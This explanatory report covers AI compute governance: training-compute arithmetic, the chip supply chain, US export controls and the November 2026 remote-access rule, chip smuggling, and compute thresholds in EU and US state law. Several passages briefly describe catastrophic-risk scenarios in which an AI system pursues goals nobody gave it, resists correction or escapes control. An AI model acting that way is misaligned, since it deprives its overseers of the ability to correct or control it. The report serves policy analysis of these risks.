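# Controlling access to computing power and coordinating AI developers to make AI safer

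## Why computing power and agreements between developers can shape AI safety

Companies build advanced AI by running enormous calculations on specialised chips in large data centres. People in the field call this computing power "compute", a word they also use for the chips and buildings. No developer can produce a leading model without a great deal of compute, so a government that influences who gets it also influences who builds advanced AI and how quickly. Developers can also agree with one another on limits, delays, tests and sharing information about dangers, either privately or with a government as broker.

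The possible harms from AI differ greatly in size. Near-term harms come from systems that already exist or soon will, and they include mass surveillance and large-scale propaganda. Catastrophic risk is the risk of damage to whole societies or to humanity, for instance through an AI-designed pathogen or a system that pursues goals nobody gave it and resists correction. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a survey by 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, lists both kinds of harm and treats human extinction as a possible outcome of the worst.

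One route to catastrophe often raised in this debate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its more capable successors. If each generation of models speeds up the research behind the next, capabilities could advance faster than people can test them, and much of this could happen inside a company before it releases anything.

### Training, inference and how to count them

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run text through the model in small pieces called tokens (each a word or part of one), compare the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks.

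Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research nonprofit that keeps a database of AI models, gives the usual rule for the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. The chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports similar figures for a real model, with 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

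In "mixture-of-experts" models, each token passes through only part of the network, and the rule counts only that active part. A regulator therefore cannot calculate such a model's training compute from its advertised size. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the figure in the worked example.

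A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip commonly used as a yardstick. Nvidia lists its speed at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the number format usual for training, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. Without the shortcut, the speed halves to about 989 trillion, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI, and Meta achieved 38 to 43%. At 40%, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, which gives the total of 29,000 chips. By Epoch AI's formula for servers and cooling, such a cluster draws roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

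The largest training runs have since gone well past that mark. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. By December 2026, the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. On the same assumptions, that would take about 275,000 H100s running for 100 days. But about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate, including many recent and leading ones, and Epoch AI allows for an error of up to thirty-fold in either direction when it has to guess both hardware and training time.

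Inference takes little compute per use, but the total can exceed what training took. It skips the adjustment step, so it needs about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. Inference therefore overtakes training in total compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which is 45 trillion in the worked example. Popular services reach that point, which is why most AI compute already went to inference when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They cite an Amazon estimate of 90% for its cloud business.

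Developers pay for large amounts of computing power because more training compute has reliably produced better models. Scaling laws, fitted to many training runs, show that pretraining loss (a model's average error in predicting unseen data) falls smoothly as compute rises. They are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear abruptly. Training compute is a good rough indicator of what a general-purpose model might be able to do, but a bad one for narrow biological or military tools, since some specialised systems perform impressively with little compute.

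### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these for a government to control, and they give four reasons.

Compute is detectable because a big training cluster needs a building the size of several football fields, a grid connection, cooling equipment and permits. The largest sites are the easiest to detect. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of just over 60 giant sites, running or under construction, with the capacity of about 12 million H100s. That is roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, so most of the world's supply is elsewhere. A 40-megawatt cluster also no longer stands out, since OpenAI alone had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. Satellite pictures of a data centre also don't show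 what its chips are calculating.

Computing power is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two users cannot have the same chip's output at the same moment, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or a leaked file. The US government learned how hard such copying is to prevent in the 1970s, when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Computing power is measurable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.

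The last reason is that the supply chain from raw machinery to a finished model includes very few firms. The table draws on Sastry and colleagues for manufacturing and design, and on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) for ownership and use.

| Stage | Main firms | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits (extreme ultraviolet lithography) | ASML | Only maker |
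| Manufacturing of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC had about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips in 2020, Samsung the rest |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in 2023 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% of world AI compute at the end of 2025 |
| Frontier development | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Probably under half of world AI compute at the end of 2025 |

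Design is the stage that has changed most. The 90% figure for Nvidia leaves out TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Google now holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly in TPUs. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. A rule written around Nvidia's products would miss a lot of AI compute. Lithography looks much harder to enter, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

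The ownership row matters because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. In the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim called the cloud a choke point in its own right. A government can hardly recover chips sold abroad, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time.

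### What a government can do with that control

Most product regulation applies when a product is sold or used. Sastry and colleagues think that is too late for the most severe AI risks. A copy of a finished model may run on a few dozen chips, too few for an inspector to notice, and thieves can steal a model that its owner never meant to release. Training, however, takes tens of thousands of chips at once, which are hard for a developer to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute in policy.

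**Visibility** is knowing who is building what. Cloud providers bill by the chip and the hour, so they can tell when a customer has used 70 million chip-hours, the amount needed for 10^26 FLOP on H100s, without reading the customer's data. Governments can require providers to report such use, or keep a register of who owns the chips. Either approach creates records that foreign spies and commercial rivals would want.

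**Allocation** means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. Britain and the United States subsidise it for academic researchers, and American export controls deny it to Chinese firms. More ambitiously, a government could set the pace of the whole field. Sastry and colleagues sketch a "compute reserve" that would buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them faster or slower depending on how safety work was going, somewhat as a central bank manages the money supply. They acknowledge that chips would cost more, the stockpile would lose value as newer chips arrived, and a few officials would have more power over a technical field than societies usually grant.

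**Enforcement** means making developers follow the rules. The simplest form is to withhold compute from a developer that breaks them. More experimental versions build limits into the hardware, for example by capping how many chips can work together or by requiring several parties to approve a very large run. Many of these ideas still need basic research, and the authors disagree about which would be wise. They recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, largely to protect privacy.

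### Why developers might bind themselves

A developer that worries about its next model can slow down, but its rivals may not. Sastry and colleagues point out in a footnote that other companies would not necessarily match one firm's pause, and that firms in other countries might not match a pause by a whole region. A rule that bound everyone would solve this, though Sastry and colleagues doubt that rival blocs would accept one.

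An AI company that stopped training for six months on safety grounds would give up rapid growth in a market like that of 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of that year, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold annually. The company could also expect its cloud provider to find another customer quickly, quite possibly a less cautious one. When xAI decided to part with its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it.

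An agreement between developers lets each firm slow down on the condition that the others do too. It might cover a ceiling on training runs, a waiting period before release, common tests, warnings about dangerous behaviour, or limits on letting AI systems carry out AI research. The number of parties is small enough to make such an agreement conceivable. In an interview from the GPT-4 period, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. He expected that leading developers would accept some oversight voluntarily at first and that cloud providers could enforce it later.

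### What each tool lacks without the other

An agreement between competitors does little if nobody can check that they are keeping it. Limits on computing power are easier to check than limits on algorithms because inspectors can count hardware. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote, argued that AI resists arms control because its advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories, while nuclear weapons are objects that inspectors can count. Their argument is right about algorithms but much less true of hardware. Uncertainty about a rival's hardware can also be dangerous. During the Cold War, American overestimates of the Soviet missile force created pressure to build more missiles, and large unexplained purchases of chips could create similar pressure between AI powers. However, Sastry and colleagues cite work showing that openness can intensify a race in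 certain cases.

Controls on compute can limit who gets chips without making those who have them more careful. For example, export controls can hold back a rival country while developers at home train whatever they like. Developers can address this with an agreement that specifies which work should stop, what tests would allow it to resume, and who decides.

Suppose the leading developers agreed not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP until a set of safety tests was in place. A developer that broke the agreement would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, or the equivalent in newer chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rent most of those chips from a handful of cloud firms, and inspectors could check the developers' declarations against the firms' billing records. Google and Meta would be harder to check because they own most of the chips they train on. Their records would come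 from the company under inspection, so someone from outside would have to verify them.

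## Export controls on AI chips and rented computing power

The United States has relied on export controls more than on any other tool to influence who gets AI compute. Chips cross borders, and the Commerce Department already had legal power over sensitive exports, so the government could start restricting them in 2022 without a new AI law. The controls mainly target China. At first they covered only chips that Chinese companies bought, but since November 2026 they have also covered many of the chips those companies rent in other countries.

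### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of products that have both military and civilian uses. The entry for AI chips describes them by performance, so it covers any chip that is fast enough, whether Google or Nvidia makes it. Before a sale, the exporter looks up the product and checks where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter must apply to BIS. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions.

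Each licence requirement comes with a review policy, which can matter more than the requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, officials reject nearly every application. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its own, so how strict the same rule is can change from one administration to the next.

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and many of them never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to chips made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a factory that depends on equipment of that kind. Advanced chip factories use American tools, so a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia can need a US licence. Under the law, a shipment between two foreign countries is a "reexport", and a change in who holds a chip or how it is used within one foreign country is a "transfer".

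### How the rules measure a chip

The rules score chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits that store each number. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, but less precisely. Multiplying by the bit length adjusts for the difference in speed, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The official definition counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and excludes the speedup from skipping zeros. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

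TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. But its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is far more useful for running finished models than you would expect from its TPP.

### From the first controls to January 2026

The controls of October 2022 covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and kept selling them to China. In October 2023, BIS closed that gap by dropping the connection test. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre, so that companies could not get round the limit by combining many small chips. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* lists two companion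 rules from the same day, one on chipmaking equipment and one that added companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need special permission to buy American goods. Nvidia responded to the October 2023 rules with the H20 chip.

The Biden administration went much further in its last week in office with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and it added a control on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Small orders were exempt outside the countries of greatest concern. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, one buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under that exception, or about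 1,700 H100s. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the next year and a half a period of uncertainty, because the abandoned rule had also written the bureau's earlier guidance into law.

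In January 2026, the US government loosened its controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below 21,000 TPP, with memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed but more and faster memory, falls under both limits. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, exceeds them. Exporters must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Chinese buyers could still apply for H200s under these rules in December 2026.

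### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were barred from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to advice from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the customer received no controlled product. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

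The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre serving certain customers on a large scale. The rule controls the hardware, though news reports often describe it as treating remote access as an export. The customers in question are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so failing to ask does not exempt a supplier.

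"Large scale" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Suppose a Japanese data centre plans to buy H100s and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. If the data centre plans to rent out only 700, the total is 11.1 million and this part of the rule does not require a licence. The count also includes linked data centres, which are connected so that they share resources and work as one. If the operator rents out those 700 and another 100 at a linked site, all to Chinese customers, the total is 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence.

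The licence requirement also applies if the operator changes its plans later. If it starts with Japanese customers and switches to Chinese ones a year later, it must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in the original export. Export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster point out that suppliers cannot use that exemption for foreign-made servers containing these chips.

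The table converts the limit into Nvidia hardware, using the company's published speeds. Each rack in the table is a cabinet of 72 connected chips that Nvidia sells as one system.

| Hardware | TPP | Number that fits under 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,824 | 758 |
| GB200 rack (Blackwell) | 2,880,000 | 4 |
| GB300 rack (Blackwell Ultra) | 4,320,000 | 2 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 10,080,000 or 14,400,000 | 1 or none |

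Nvidia gives two speeds for Vera Rubin, one for training and a higher one for inference, and the result depends on which one officials accept.

At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train Trinity Large twice. Training the largest Llama 3 model on the same chips would take about four years, and the biggest models of 2026 are far beyond what these chips could train. The limit restricts inference less than training because it applies separately to each data centre or linked group. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could easily run a copy of a finished model at each site, but training one large model across all ten would be slow and difficult.

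Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot take back chips already in Malaysia, but most operators will want the next generation, which it can deny them. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared have until 21 December 2026 to arrive.

The rule has several other parts:

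- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS considers these countries likely places for chips to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sale.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops, are exempt from the data-centre limit.
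- Chip factories must already presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Designers in certain countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, including its control on model parameters, though the government applied export controls to some finished models separately in 2026.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government skipped the usual notice-and-comment period, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place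 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Comments are open until 19 January 2027, after the rule takes effect.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so how much the rule restricts access depends on how many licences BIS grants. Morrison Foerster considers some of the claims in the rule open to dispute, particularly what they imply about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal.

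### How many chips reached China anyway

Smugglers usually sell chips to a company in a third country, which passes them on. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, gives a much higher estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is equivalent to around 1.1 million H100s, or roughly 2.5% of world AI compute. The share would be higher if many of the chips are newer models, which do more work per watt.

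Their method starts from the gap between the number of chips the firm counts leaving factories and the smaller number it can find in data centres outside China. Public trade figures also suggest that chips are reaching China. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Chinese customs officers record where a machine was made, while Taiwanese officers record where it goes first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. Most of these servers could in principle be ordinary ones, which are legal to sell, so Nanos and colleagues divide value by quantity to get an average price. The machines passing through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits a server full of AI chips much better than an ordinary one.

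This is good evidence that large numbers of AI servers reach China through other countries, but it supports only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the public figures for 2026. If each server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips. They would draw around 0.3 gigawatts if each used as much power as an H100. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on private data that the firm sells to subscribers. Some of the 2026 imports may also have been legal, since BIS could license H200s from January.

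Prosecutors have begun to pursue individual cases. The largest publicly known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly agreed to $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing.

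Bills now before Congress would require technical location checks on exported chips, which could make this kind of diversion easier to detect. The bills would not affect chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad, because no export takes place.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

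Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones. Five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese firms share the rest with other owners, including xAI, CoreWeave and several governments. An Epoch AI survey of large AI clusters found that about 15% of their combined performance was in China in early 2025, and 75% was in the United States. However, the survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners had reason not to disclose their chips.

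The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. An earlier Epoch AI comparison, covering a shorter period, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so controls that delay these companies' training also delay the release of models that everyone else can use freely.

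The seven-month gap between American and Chinese developers doesn't measure the effect of the export controls. Without them, the gap might have been four months, or none. American developers also had more money, and Chinese developers could narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

Moonshot, a Beijing developer, normally releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests the loophole BIS closed in November was important. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and may not release it before the first quarter of 2027. One source attributed the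 existing delay partly to better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected the chip rule to lengthen it.

These forecasts come from people at companies that would like looser rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the lag could reach nine months, which would be within the range of the past three years. Z.AI has also found a partial way round the shortage. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

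The market reacted to the rule within days. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for some data centres on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that by early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that the companies involved had delayed or cancelled. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and late November. A drop that small could have several causes, but one would expect it if Chinese customers were leaving and nobody had yet replaced them.

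### Buying time or building a competitor

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve an American lead while China lacks a good substitute for Nvidia. Figures for Chinese chip production support this argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's TPP, so this output would equal roughly 490,000 H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google, shipped the equivalent in about three weeks during the third quarter of 2026. Huawei has Chinese competitors and may have exceeded its plan, but neither would close a gap that large. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is roughly right, China has gained more computing power from smuggled Nvidia chips than from a year of Huawei's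 production.

Opponents of the controls accept that Chinese chips are worse but argue that the controls will push China to improve them. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's hardware and software. Without Nvidia chips, it has to use Huawei's, and its orders help fund the next Huawei chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument for years. He has a financial interest in it, though that does not make it wrong. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond to the November rule by moving training to China and keeping inference overseas, which would send more money and engineering talent to Chinese hardware.

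The argument has two weaknesses. First, China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, and its 2015 industrial plan set targets for domestic chips. In 2025, after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. A government that turns down available foreign chips will probably build its own industry whatever the United States does. Second, money alone does not make advanced chips. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and a guaranteed market for Huawei is worth less if its factories cannot meet the demand. Chip controls increase China's incentive to build its own industry, but equipment controls make that harder, so the case for buying time is much stronger when both are in place. How much time they buy is hard to say because it depends on Chinese progress in lithography and memory, which outsiders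 cannot easily observe.

Another objection is that export controls make it harder to negotiate with China, which would eventually have to be part of any agreement to limit dangerous AI development. The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy, though Washington could also offer to relax them as part of a deal. Smuggling would complicate an agreement to limit compute, because each side would first have to declare its chips, and an honest Chinese declaration would incriminate the people who smuggled them. Some kind of amnesty might be necessary first.

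The November rule could also cause friction with countries whose help would be useful. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Singapore and Malaysia host many of the data centres that international inspectors would have to visit, and the United States has just classed both, along with three other countries, as diversion risks.

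### A security rule as a safety rule

BIS's stated reasons for the November rule overlap with AI safety concerns. The agency warns that a hostile government could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Limiting training compute makes it harder for the countries the rule covers to do these things, at least with models that need large training runs.

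However, the rule restricts developers by nationality, regardless of how they behave. A Chinese company that tests its models thoroughly faces the same limit as one that does not, and an American company faces no limit. The rule does not require safety tests or reports on dangerous capabilities. Accidents are just as possible at American companies as at Chinese ones, so the rule leaves most of the risk of an accident in place.

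Stopping Chinese companies from renting chips may slightly increase the computing power that goes to companies at the frontier. The world's total computing power stays about the same, because the chips can be rented to others. Asian data centres were already approaching American customers in November to fill the space.

The exemption for recommender systems is another sign of the rule's purpose. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security, which is probably true. But they strongly influence what many people read and watch, so a policy aimed at near-term harms such as propaganda would have little reason to exempt them.

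The controls can still help safety in two indirect ways. They keep down the number of developers able to train the most capable models, so fewer companies have to agree before a joint limit can work. They also give the leading developers time, since one that is seven months ahead could spend three months on testing and still be first. But nothing requires it to do so, and American companies are racing one another as well as China. A lead over Moonshot gives OpenAI little time for testing if Anthropic is a few weeks behind. The lead helps safety only if the companies that have it agree on how to use it.

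The paperwork may also prove valuable. Data centres must now investigate who owns and controls their customers, and track how much compute they supply to those the rule covers. Before November, few had a legal reason to do either. Similar records could support reporting on companies of any nationality, although that would require a different rule.

### The bills before Congress

BIS can change its rules without a vote, as it did in both directions in 2026. Congress is now close to fixing part of the policy in law. Three export-control bills are in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times on 9 December 2026:

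- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. H200s would remain subject to case-by-case licensing.
- The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling and contains the location checks.
- The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and would press allied countries to adopt the same limits as the United States. ASML, which is Dutch, has the most to lose.

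A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access and so strengthen the legal basis for the November rule.

In 2025, a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. In early December 2026, senators from both parties questioned Huang about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China, and his testimony helped build support for the new package. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of this year's defence bill on 8 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and The Business Times expected this one to pass within days. The president would then have to sign it.

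## Training-compute thresholds and customer checks by cloud providers

A compute threshold triggers legal duties when the compute used to train a model passes a set amount. Unlike export controls, it applies to developers of any nationality and doesn't restrict access to chips. The European Union and three US states now have thresholds in law. In all four jurisdictions, developers calculate their own training compute. Cloud providers hold billing records that could confirm the figure, but these laws give them no role in calculating or checking it.

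### What the law counts, and who counts it

Lawmakers cannot name dangerous models that nobody has built yet, and testing every model thoroughly would cost too much. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), describe a threshold as a way to pre-select models, using training compute as a proxy for capability. Developers of models above the threshold face evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring.

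President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first working example of a training-compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. The order's main threshold was 10^26 FLOP, which no model on the market had reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but all three state laws use the same 10^26 FLOP threshold.

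California's SB 53 applies the 10^26 FLOP threshold to "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (shorter training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks) or other material modification. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold during reinforcement learning.

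A developer's duties can begin before its model reaches the compute threshold. California's definition covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" that much compute. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Neither California nor the EU requires an outsider to check the developer's compute figure.

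The state laws place more duties on larger developers. Every "frontier developer", meaning one that trains a model above the compute threshold, must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and report to the state every three months on the risks of using its models internally. These quarterly reports cover models that are never released to the public, including any that the company uses to build their successors.

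"Catastrophic risk" here means that a single incident threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted criminally without meaningful supervision or escaped control. This narrow definition would not normally cover a propaganda campaign or mass surveillance. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, thinks it is right to leave such harms to other laws, which deal with how people use AI systems.

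### The four laws compared

The state columns below are based on the bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026), and the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
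| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
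| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit a year later |

The EU threshold is ten times lower but more flexible. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. The three American laws give no state agency that power.

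New York's original text was broader in that it covered distilled models, but it also required that training had cost at least $100 million. The legislature dropped both provisions in amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, which brought the law close to California's. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes one large remaining difference. New York has created an office inside its financial regulator, which large developers will fund and which has broad power to write rules. California's emergency services agency, which receives the reports there, has no such general power.

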